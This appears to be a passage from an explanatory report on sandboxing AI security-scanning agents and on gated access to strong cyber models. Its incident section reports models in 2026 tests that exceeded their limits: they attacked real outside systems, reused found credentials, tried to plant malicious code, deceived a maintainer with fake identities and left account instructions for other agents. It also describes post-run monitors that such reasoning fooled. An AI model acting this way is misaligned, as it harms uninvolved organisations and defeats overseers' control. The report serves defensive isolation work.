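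| Anthropic's internal research model | Internet open by mistake | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
| OpenAI model | Internet open by mistake; fictional target shared a real domain name | Exploited a website, then found and used credentials for operating it |
| Meta model | Internet open by mistake | Exploited a flaw in an outside service |
| Gemini | Internet open by mistake; fictional target shared a real company's name | Guessed passwords in one case and used publicly posted credentials in two others |
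| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at AISI | Internet open on purpose, with no clear rules for its use | Tried to plant malicious code and deceive people; AISI found no real-world harm |

Anthropic and OpenAI say their models were wrongly told that they had no internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

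The matching name was another accident. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers usually check that a fictional company's name isn't in use, but they missed a little-known website. The models also had the simulated target's internal addresses, and nearly all runs stayed inside the simulation. Irregular attributes the other developers' incidents to the same underlying problem, so those incidents are probably better evidence of one mistake affecting several models than of independent failures at each company.

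Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because a model doing the exercise correctly also looks like an attacker. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity. Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 test runs, also missed the January incident with Opus 4.6. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

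In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. It withdrew that view in September and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task.

The change is based partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run after recognizing that its target was real, which Anthropic had found encouraging, but it kept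 attacking in most of the repeated runs.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. The company is unsure how far these rates apply to real systems. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. A bug-finding harness falls somewhere between the simulated test and ordinary use, because its agents look for ways to exploit software but normally have a copy of it to work on.

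Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But capable models have broken out of isolated test environments, so cutting off the internet is not a complete defence.

### An open network at AISI

AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools and work more like human attackers. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not approved, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

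The agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's other systems. The sandbox therefore protected AISI, but not the people the agents could reach over the internet. It also didn't isolate the agents from each other. One left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

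This activity began on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, but noticed the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. Mistakes in some task prompts had led agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But this only partly explains what happened, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the right instructions.

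### What the developers changed

According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company has since added a monitor that detects attempts to probe or leave the environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. When it reviewed recent internal tests, it found that models had taken advantage of other misconfigured sandboxes, though they had not compromised any outside system in these cases.

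Outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.
- The testers verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- They also confirm that the model can solve the task within the rules, because agents often look for other routes when it can't.
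- The prompt states limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and makes no claims about what the model can reach.
- A monitor watches the run and stops it if the model exceeds its limits.

The wording rule also applies to the team whose model fetched from GitHub. A false claim about the network doesn't stop an agent from using the network, and it gives the agent a reason to doubt that the systems it finds are real.

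Monitors can fail too. Anthropic tested some monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run for signs of sabotage and reckless behaviour. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The new monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour.

Irregular says it has fixed the known problems, is expanding manual review and plans to recheck fictional names before each run because people keep registering new domains. In August, OpenAI announced a review of how it and outside testers agree on isolation, credentials and monitoring. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most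 of its work around the start of October.

### The sandbox as a test bed

A sandbox also lets agents test the conclusions they draw from reading code. Anthropic says teams got significantly fewer findings that nobody could exploit when they gave agents a sandbox to compile code, run tests and try out proofs.

One offensive-security team, which attacks systems to test them, accepts a finding only if the agent can build a proof and run it on a test bed. After six weeks, the team said that test beds, live systems and running the proofs had improved its results more than anything else. This is one team's impression, but it matches Cloudflare's experience.

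A software library may have nothing to attack until another program uses it. One team scanning open-source packages therefore has its harness build a small mock application around each package and run the proof-of-concept exploit against the application. The result is meaningful only if the mock application uses the package as real programs do. If it passes untrusted input to a function that real programs call only with trusted data, the exploit will succeed but few users will be at risk.

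The same problem arises with larger systems. Suppose the website puts uploaded address books in a queue that the preview feature reads from. If the sandbox has no queue, the preview feature won't run, and the agent may miss bugs in it. If the sandbox lacks the firewall that protects the real website, the agent may report attacks that the firewall would block. Anthropic warns about both errors. But a faithful copy takes longer to build and gives the agent more to interfere with.

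Isolation can also make tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. A harness that examines its owner's code can mostly avoid this problem, since a queue or database can run inside the sandbox. Anthropic advises allowing network access only during setup, while the harness downloads libraries and builds the target. The team then turns off network access, saves a snapshot and starts every scan from it. During the scan, the sandbox can contact only the model.

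### Scanning without a sandbox

Some systems depend on so many cloud services and databases that building a realistic copy is impractical. Anthropic suggests that teams in this position start by having a model read the code, and build a sandbox later if the number of findings justifies it. Several teams, including Anthropic's own, have found this effective.

Independent evidence supports them. Galea Curmi and Wilde's agents found their flaws by reading the code, although the researchers then tested the findings with proofs of concept. In the AnyPoC experiment, reading the code was enough to reject most of the false reports the system caught.

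Without a running target, verification takes longer because nobody can demonstrate that a finding is real, and Anthropic tells teams to allow more time for it. A second agent can look for a length check that the first one missed, but it can make the same mistake about how the program behaves, so an engineer still has to trace the code path by hand or build a test.

This trade-off probably suits web applications better than C programs. A missing permission check is often visible in the code, as with the web shop's invoices. Whether a memory error is reachable may depend on exact sizes and the order of events, so it is easier to test than to work out from the code. Cloudflare also got more false positives from C and C++ projects, so a team scanning those would have more reports to check and less certainty about each.

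Google offers beginners a compromise in which a person starts each stage of Mantis and approves every sensitive command before it runs. This lets a small team try the tool before building an unattended system. But this approach works only if the person reads and understands each command, which becomes unrealistic once many agents work at once.

Even a scan that only reads code needs some isolation. The agent could come across planted instructions, and on an ordinary laptop it may have access to a command line, a network connection and the developer's keys. Anthropic's advice to read code in a container with no credentials therefore applies even to teams that never run the target.

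## What does gVisor do, and what else does a safe setup need?

gVisor is an open-source sandbox that puts its own kernel between a container and the host machine's kernel. This extra kernel runs as an ordinary program, so a team can add it to an existing container setup without starting a virtual machine for every job. gVisor makes it much harder for a corrupted program to take over the host. But it doesn't choose which outside addresses an agent may contact or keep passwords out of the agent's files, so a safe setup needs other measures too.

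### Following one system call

The address-book importer reads a customer's uploaded file by making system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel. One call opens the file and another reads from it.

In an ordinary container, these calls go straight to the host's kernel. The kernel gives each container its own view of files, processes and network connections, and it can refuse some kinds of call. Docker, a widely used container program, blocks about 44 kinds by default, according to Anthropic's deployment guide *Securely deploying AI agents*. The kernel carries out every other call that passes its checks, using values the importer supplied. gVisor's documentation describes a program in this position as "only one system call away from host compromise".

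In gVisor, the importer makes the same calls, but they never run on the host. gVisor's *Platform Guide* explains that the default interception method, Systrap, has the host's kernel stop each call and send a signal to the thread that made it. The signal hands control to gVisor, where a component called the Sentry does the kernel's work. The Sentry reimplements much of Linux in Go, a memory-safe language, and has its own file systems, network stack and list of processes. If the importer requests its own process number, for example, the Sentry finds it in that list and returns it without making a system call to the host.

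The uploaded file is on the host, so a companion process called the Gofer opens it. The Gofer manages the container's files and has slightly more access to the host than the Sentry does, according to gVisor's *Security Model*. It passes the Sentry a handle to the file, and the Sentry reads the data with its own call to the host and gives it to the importer.

In a microVM, a program's system calls go to the guest kernel, a complete Linux kernel inside the virtual machine. If the program reads a file that the guest kernel doesn't already have in memory, the kernel requests the data from a virtual disk. The virtual machine monitor, a program on the host, receives the request and reads the data from a file that holds the disk's contents. The processor's hardware keeps the guest inside the virtual machine except at certain controlled exits.

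The host's kernel reads the file in all three cases. With gVisor or a microVM, though, an attacker who controls the importer can't write the request that the host's kernel receives.

### What an attacker still faces

An attacker inside gVisor would first need to exploit a bug in the Sentry. That wouldn't be enough to control the host, because the Sentry runs with few privileges and behind a filter that blocks it from starting other programs or opening network connections through the host. The attacker would also need to exploit a bug in the host's kernel, which shares no code with the Sentry.

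In a microVM, an attacker who takes over the guest kernel still controls only the virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, says the attacker would have to escape the virtual machine monitor to reach the host. Firecracker, the monitor Amazon uses for some cloud services, emulates only a few hardware devices, which leaves less code to attack.

It isn't clear that either boundary is always stronger. gVisor's developers argue that hardware virtualization doesn't make a system safe by itself, because the code that imitates devices can be complex and have bugs. They have an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's guide also says that virtual machines aren't automatically more secure than gVisor. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of several products, found gVisor's security the strongest on five of six measures, which include attack surface, information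 leaks and past vulnerabilities. Programs in gVisor could still learn two small details about the host, its total memory and the product name stored in its firmware.

*AI Code Sandboxes* also found that gVisor released fixes between 165 and 458 days before the matching vulnerabilities appeared in the CVE catalogue. Teams that update regularly benefit from these early fixes, but a team that waits for a public warning could run a vulnerable version for a year after a fix was available.

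Some attacks don't go through the kernel. gVisor offers little protection against side channels, in which a program infers secrets from effects such as hardware timing. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) warns that gVisor sandboxes started from the same container image may leak information this way through files they share. An attack on the software that starts containers could also cause a container to start without gVisor. A corrupted importer can still use everything the team has put inside its sandbox.

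### Choosing between four methods

Anthropic's deployment guide rates four ways to isolate an agent. The ratings summarize engineering judgment, so they are more useful for narrowing the choice than for predicting how a particular setup will perform.

| Method | Kernel that handles the program's calls | Isolation | Slowdown | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The host's | Good, with secure defaults | Very low | Low |
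| Ordinary container | The host's | Depends on the setup | Low | Medium |
| gVisor | The Sentry | Excellent, if set up correctly | Medium to high | Medium |
| Virtual machine, including microVMs | The guest's | Excellent, if set up correctly | High | Medium to high |

An operating-system sandbox uses features already in Linux or macOS to restrict a program to certain folders and network addresses. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime needs no container image and includes a proxy, a program that forwards approved network traffic. Sandbox-runtime gets a better isolation rating than an ordinary container, even though both share the host's kernel. This is apparently because it starts with safe settings, while a container's settings may be very loose.

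These lighter tools suit agents that run many short commands. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents one such tool, argues that containers and microVMs take too much setup for a Python script that finishes in 50 milliseconds. Sandlock is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds without administrator rights. A harness that spends minutes compiling a C program gains little from a faster start, and sharing the host's kernel is most dangerous during its crash tests.

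MicroVMs also start quickly. Anthropic says Firecracker can boot one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system built on Firecracker, reports boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Either delay is trivial in a scan that lasts hours, so the "high" slowdown in the table probably describes conventional virtual machines better than Firecracker.

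Finding machines that can run microVMs is the harder problem. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, say that microVMs must run directly on physical servers, while gVisor runs inside the ordinary virtual machines that cloud companies rent out. This made gVisor much cheaper for Tencent, the Chinese technology company where they work. Some cloud machines do allow one virtual machine to run inside another. For those that don't, Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on Kubernetes clusters, recommends gVisor in *gVisor Isolation*.

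gVisor can't replace a virtual machine for every test, because it imitates only Linux. One of Cloudflare's agents, for instance, requested a machine running FreeBSD, another operating system, to confirm a proof of concept. A Linux container couldn't have provided this, with or without gVisor.

### How much gVisor slows a scan

The cost depends on how often a program needs the kernel. Anthropic's guide gives these approximate figures:

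| Work | Effect of gVisor |
|---|---|
| Calculation | Almost no slowdown |
| Simple system calls | About 2 times slower |
| Opening and closing many files | Up to 10 to 200 times slower |

gVisor doesn't slow calculation, because the processor runs the program's instructions directly. gVisor's *Performance Guide* says that reading and writing memory isn't slowed either, once the Sentry has set up that memory. AddressSanitizer's checks are mostly calculation and memory access, so gVisor should slow them very little. Compiling the importer could be much slower, because a compiler opens many small files.

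Opening files in gVisor has long been slow. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) already examined the delay added by going through the Gofer. gVisor's *Rootfs Overlay* (2023) attributes the delay to exchanging messages with the Gofer and to the system call that the host then has to perform. The developers introduced a more efficient message protocol and now keep much of the file tree in memory, so looking up a file's details is quick. Creating a folder or renaming a file still requires a call to the host.

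Anthropic doesn't explain how it obtained its figures, and the upper end may be out of date. The measurements in gVisor's guide mostly use an older interception method that Systrap replaced in 2023. A team should time its own build. It could also keep temporary files in an in-memory directory inside the sandbox to avoid most requests to the host.

gVisor probably won't slow the agent itself noticeably. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and 20 to 40 percent to the time it took to read files in sequence. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so the added delay hardly mattered. The slowdown would be much greater for a fuzzer that starts the importer thousands of times.

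### Tencent's 74,379 comparisons

Because gVisor reimplements Linux, it can behave differently from Linux. A test might then fail because of the sandbox, and the harness might wrongly attribute the failure to a patch.

Tan and colleagues tested how often this happens. Tencent trains coding agents by having them work on software projects in millions of gVisor sandboxes a day. The engineers ran 74,379 test cases from ten collections both in gVisor and in ordinary containers, then used AI agents to investigate cases that failed only in gVisor. The table shows the share of cases that passed in three of the collections and overall.

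| Collection | Cases | Ordinary container | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

The fixes raised gVisor's pass rate by about 1.7 percentage points, or nearly 1,300 cases. Many failures came from a few projects, so one fix could resolve hundreds of them. A mistake in how gVisor reported events made tmux, a program for managing command-line sessions, use almost an entire processor core while idle. Another project failed because gVisor hadn't implemented a system call for copying part of a file. Tencent has contributed more than ten fixes to gVisor.

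gVisor's slightly higher final score doesn't mean that it runs Linux programs better than Linux does. Some tests pass or fail by chance, and the totals can hide failures in gVisor that happen to balance failures elsewhere. In Multi-SWE-RL, gVisor still passed about 65 fewer cases. The engineers also measured the final rates on the same collections they had used to find the problems, so a project outside those collections may run into problems that nobody has fixed yet.

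Many apparent gVisor failures had other causes. One Android project's tests often failed in gVisor because one part of the build deleted a folder while another part was writing to it. The same tests also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container. gVisor's slower system calls had made this clash more likely, and running the two steps separately fixed it.

Tan and colleagues recommend that engineers repeat any failed test in an ordinary container before blaming gVisor. For a bug-finding harness, this is safest before the scan, using the project's own tests on a disposable machine. Repeating an agent's proof of concept in an ordinary container would run the riskiest code without gVisor's protection.

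### AddressSanitizer and debuggers

AddressSanitizer probably works normally in gVisor, but the evidence is mostly indirect. gVisor's list of tested applications includes Claude Code and several databases, but not AddressSanitizer or the debugger gdb. Tencent's comparison covered ordinary software tests, which seldom depend on the details of how a program crashes.

AddressSanitizer probably works in gVisor. It needs to reserve a large area of memory for its records, and gVisor's table of system calls lists the call for reserving memory as fully supported. Google also suggests using gVisor for crash tests, which would be odd if AddressSanitizer failed there.

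AddressSanitizer could conflict with gVisor because it reserves memory at fixed addresses. In *gVisor and something introduced between 3.3.1 and 3.7.1* (2025), a mailing-list discussion, a user reported that programs built with the Cosmopolitan toolkit crashed in gVisor. Justine Tunney replied that gVisor was probably refusing a request for memory at a fixed address. Nobody in that discussion was testing AddressSanitizer.

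Other debugging tools have clearer problems. In *Running gdb inside gVisor hits segmentation faults*, GitHub user xinyangge ran gdb 100 times on a program that only exits successfully. The test consistently produced memory-access crashes in a 2025 version of gVisor but none in an ordinary Docker container. Yet the user in the Cosmopolitan discussion examined a crash with a debugger inside gVisor, so debuggers can work at least some of the time.

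ThreadSanitizer, which looks for mistakes in how parallel threads share memory, may also fail. According to a bug report on Launchpad, newer versions sometimes restart a program without address randomization, a defence that places the program's data at unpredictable locations. Turning it off requires a system call that gVisor doesn't implement. gVisor also lacks support for the processor's performance counters, which some debugging and profiling tools need.

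These problems could cause a harness to miss real bugs or report false ones. If AddressSanitizer can't start, the harness may record that the importer handled a malformed file safely. If the harness treats any crash under gdb as proof of a bug, it may report one in a program that has none. A simple precaution is to compile two tiny programs before the scan, one with a known overflow and one without, and check that AddressSanitizer reports only the overflow.

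### What the developers ask for

The published harnesses don't agree on the right boundary.

| Source | Where targets run | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reference design | gVisor containers, with agents in gVisor too | Network access only to the model; target built from a specified version |
| Anthropic's article of 27 May | A microVM or full virtual machine | Network access only to the model; no credentials; a clean snapshot for each run |
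| Google's Mantis | Containers with no network, in a dedicated virtual machine; gVisor suggested for crash tests | No access to production systems, sensitive data or internal networks; further hardening for unattended use |
| Cloudflare's harness | A lighter sandbox that shares the host's kernel | Looser Docker settings if the harness itself runs in Docker |

Anthropic's two entries come from the same article, which doesn't explain why its example is less strict than its advice. The most likely reason is that people need to be able to run the example on whatever Linux machine they have, and gVisor works with Docker and needs no special hardware. Anthropic's deployment guide also gives gVisor and virtual machines the same isolation rating, so the company may not consider the difference very important.

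Google uses a virtual machine to separate the whole harness from the company's systems, and gVisor to add another barrier around the most dangerous code. Google treats the hardening as mandatory when Mantis runs around the clock, because nobody is there to approve commands. The virtual machine also limits the damage if an agent runs code outside the container.

Cloudflare built its sandbox with `unshare`, a Linux command that starts a program with its own view of parts of the system, such as files and processes. This is quick, but a kernel bug could still expose the host. Cloudflare scans its own repositories, so it has less reason to expect hostile code than a team that scans strangers' projects, though it still has to trust the outside libraries in those repositories.

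Cloudflare's sandbox won't start inside Docker unless the team turns off two of Docker's protections, a filter on system calls and a set of rules called AppArmor. The agent's tests then run in a sandbox, but the container around it is weaker than usual. Anyone who copies this arrangement should probably run the whole harness in a virtual machine that contains nothing else of value.

### What a kernel boundary leaves out

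A separate kernel doesn't provide egress control, a limit on which outside addresses a sandbox can contact. gVisor lets programs make network connections much as an ordinary container does. Anthropic's guide recommends removing the container's network and giving it a single local channel, a Unix socket, to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy forwards requests only to approved addresses. A microVM can use a similar channel to its host.

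Removing the network works better than only setting a program to use a proxy, because some programs ignore that setting, and without a network they can't connect. The list of approved addresses should be short, since an agent can send data to any address on it. Anthropic warns that a proxy that checks only the host name a program supplies may miss traffic to other hosts. A proxy that decrypts traffic gives more control but is harder to set up.

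Cloud machines need an extra rule that blocks the metadata server, an internal service they can usually contact and that may provide credentials for the team's cloud account. *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, a guide to testing AI-written code, describes a setup that blocks this server and the company's internal networks but leaves the public internet open for downloading libraries. Open internet access is too permissive for an agent that looks for exploits, as the 2026 testing incidents showed.

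The proxy can also hold the key for the model and add it to each request, so the agent never sees it. This doesn't protect other secrets in the source code. Anthropic points out that even a read-only copy can include private keys, or passwords in settings files, and suggests copying only the source files the agent needs. According to SecurityBrief US, Google Cloud recommends short-lived credentials tied to particular repositories and branches. These could be useful for the part of the harness that downloads code or submits patches, which can run outside the agent's sandbox.

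The test environment also needs to stay the same from one run to the next, which a kernel boundary doesn't ensure. Anthropic recommends fixing the build commands and the versions of the container image, source code and libraries, and storing local copies so that the build doesn't need a network. The team should run the project's existing tests before saving a snapshot of the environment, so that every scan starts from a working program. The snapshot also preserves anything a malicious build script has changed, so the build needs its own sandbox, even though it happens before the agents start.

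gVisor's *Applications* explains that gVisor can't enforce limits on memory or processor use between programs in the same sandbox. The host can limit the sandbox as a whole, but a runaway importer could still take all the memory that the agent beside it needs. Separate sandboxes prevent this. Anthropic's example for an ordinary container allows 2 GB of memory, two processors and 100 processes. AddressSanitizer uses a lot of extra memory, so a harness may need a higher limit.

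Logs have to be stored where the agent can't change them. The proxy can record every outside request, and gVisor can report suspicious activity inside the sandbox to a separate monitor. *Tracekit Box* sends each of the agent's tool calls through a program the agent can't reach, which signs a record of the call. Investigators can then detect whether anyone has altered the log.

### A sample specification

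Suppose a team wants to scan the address-book importer overnight, unattended, on a rented cloud machine. The specification below combines the published advice. The resource limits are starting points that the team would adjust after a trial run.

| Part | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | A dedicated virtual machine, deleted after the scan | An attacker who gets out of a container finds no other work or data on the machine |
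| Internal access | No route to production, company networks or the metadata server | The scan needs none of them, and each could turn a small failure into a serious one |
| Kernel boundary | gVisor with Systrap around every container | It works on a rented virtual machine and keeps programs away from that machine's kernel |
| gVisor version | The latest release, checked before each scan | Fixes can come out months before the public warning |
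| Separate containers | One each for the agent, target and verifier | A corrupted importer can't change the agent's files, and the verifier starts fresh |
| Target's network | None | The importer only has to read a file |
| Agent's network | One socket to a proxy that forwards requests only to the model | The agent can't work without the model but doesn't need other sites |
| Credentials | None in any container; the proxy adds the model's key | The agent can't leak a key it doesn't have |
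| Source code | A read-only copy without settings files or private keys | The agent can't edit the original to fake a bug or find a stray password |
| Working directory | In memory, cleared after each run, with permission to run programs | Builds are faster in gVisor, and the agent can run what it compiles |
| User account | An ordinary user with no special privileges | A corrupted program has fewer system features to misuse |
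| Versions | Fixed image, source code, compiler, libraries and build commands | The finder and verifier test the same program that customers use |
| Snapshot | Saved after the build succeeds and the old tests pass, then loaded for every run | Files from one run can't affect the next |
| Limits | 4 GB of memory, two processors and ten minutes per test, enforced from outside | A malformed address book may make the importer use up memory or run forever |
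| Logs | Commands, test results and proxy requests, stored outside the machine | Engineers can check what happened even after they delete the machine |
| Alarm | Stop the run and alert a person after any attempt to reach a blocked address | A blocked attempt may be the first sign that an agent has exceeded its task |
| Check before each run | Outside connections fail, gVisor is active, and AddressSanitizer reports a known overflow | A mistake in the setup could expose other systems or make every test result wrong |

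The team should check that gVisor is active by running `dmesg` in the same kind of container it will use for the scan. `dmesg` normally prints messages from the kernel, but inside gVisor it prints "Starting gVisor..." followed by invented messages such as "Searching for needles in stacks". gVisor's quick test command, `runsc do`, isn't suitable for the scan because it gives programs read-only access to all of the host's files by default.

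If the team has access to suitable hardware, it could run the target in a Firecracker microVM instead, as Anthropic's article recommends. This would be sensible for code written by strangers or for agents that build complete exploits. Most other settings would stay the same, because a microVM doesn't remove passwords from source code or control which addresses an agent may contact.

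## Who can use the strongest models, and how is access restricted?

Anyone can copy a published harness, but most of the strongest models run only on servers that their developers control. The harness has to send its requests there, so the developer can choose whom to serve and which requests to refuse. Offering a model or tool only to approved users or for approved uses is called gated access. Developers have five main ways to gate access, and they often combine them.

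| Gate | Who runs it | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to chosen partners | The developer, sometimes with a government | Everyone else from using the model | Another company from releasing a similar model |
| Automatic blocking | The developer | Requests that look like attacks | Attacks that look like ordinary security work |
| Identity checks | The developer | Anonymous users and people with no security work to describe | Misuse by an approved user, or by a thief with that user's account |
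| Hosted scanning | The developer or an approved security company | Users from giving the model other tasks | Misuse of the findings |
| Removing attack material from training | The developer, before release | Some of the model's ability to attack software | People who download the model from training it further |

Only the removal of training material still has an effect once people have downloaded a model.

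### Release to chosen partners

Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and decided not to offer it to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, it gave access to partners such as Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model.

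By then Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Mozilla used the model to ship 271 extra fixes in its April release, more than 20 times its monthly average.

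Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That number might fall, because outside reviewers had lowered the severity of many findings from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. Anthropic was also admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

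This brought the total to about 200 organisations. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Choosing partners one by one protects the most widely used software first, but it can't reach that many users.

### Blocking dangerous requests

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company now sells the same underlying model in two forms with different safeguards: the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2. In Fable, automatic filters block or limit work in risky areas, including security work that could help attackers as well as defenders.

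Cycode, a software-security company that joined Anthropic's programme for professionals, describes two categories of blocked request. Some activities, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, have little or no defensive use, and Anthropic doesn't unblock them for anyone. Others, such as exploiting a vulnerability, also have clear defensive uses, so Anthropic can adjust the filters for approved users.

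The second category is hard to police because a request to crash one's own address-book importer may look just like a request to crash somebody else's. A filter strict enough to stop attackers who describe their work innocently also stops honest engineers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

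Outsiders also can't easily tell how well the filters stop attackers. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. Yet customers already had access to Fable 5 by 12 June, when a White House directive led the company to suspend it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

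### Identity checks for security professionals

Anthropic and OpenAI relax their safeguards for people who can show who they are and what they do. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* date from 6 October, and those in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) date from 10 August.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and rating vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit on users |
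| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 users, with proof of offensive security work |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | General-purpose models only |
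| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Vulnerability research, testing exploits, other security tests | Organisations and individuals | Gives access to models trained for security work |

Anthropic's October rules widened access to its Mythos models, which only about 50 organisations could use six months earlier. Every tier now includes Mythos models, so an independent researcher who pays for an ordinary subscription and passes an identity check can apply to use one. The original Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million input tokens, down from the $25 that Glasswing members were to pay for Mythos Preview after their credits ran out.

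An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days. Red Team applications should take two weeks but currently take longer because of high demand. An in-house team must supply evidence such as security certifications or a redacted test report, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

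Identity checks can't predict what someone will do with a model, so the developers also monitor approved users. Anthropic requires most of them to let it store their data for safety monitoring. It bans denial-of-service attacks, extortion and several other activities in every tier, and it can withdraw access at any time. It also requires frequent changes of access keys to make stolen accounts less useful. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys. Anthropic asks organisations to attest to many of their security controls, so its check of those controls relies partly on their word.

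Approval alone may not be enough to get a model's help with advanced security work, because the model may still refuse. OpenAI puts filters around its models and also trains the models to refuse some requests. Daybreak Blue removes the filters but not the trained refusals. OpenAI tested how often models complete advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with the filters and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3 percent.

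These requests come from the riskiest end of security work, so Daybreak Blue may still be useful for finding bugs despite the 2.0 percent figure. In another OpenAI test, where agents searched code for vulnerabilities, built proofs and wrote reports, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter reports. Sol with Daybreak Blue also did best on the standard version of ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for the V8 engine in Google's Chrome browser, so a model can evidently refuse exploit work in one setting and do it in another. A team that mainly wants to find and fix bugs may lose little by choosing the lower tier, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders.

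OpenAI has also used GPT-5.6-Cyber itself, and found two flaws in V8 that an attacker could have combined. It reported them to Google, which has released a fix. OpenAI also says it has found more than 400 kernel vulnerabilities that could give an attacker extra privileges on a popular operating system, but it hasn't named the system, so outsiders can't yet check the count. A newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, appears in Anthropic's comparison of security models.

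### Scans without access to the model

A developer can also run the harness for users and give them only the results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward an attack. A user who receives only a list of patches can't steer the model.

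Claude Security, Anthropic's hosted scanner for large customers, has run on Mythos models since 21 August. A user selects a repository and receives findings, each with a category, severity, confidence rating and suggested fix. The user can open Claude Code to write the patch, but only with the models the organisation already has, and a person must approve every change. For now, Anthropic also lets security companies build Mythos into their products, but only if their customers can neither prompt the model nor see its raw output.

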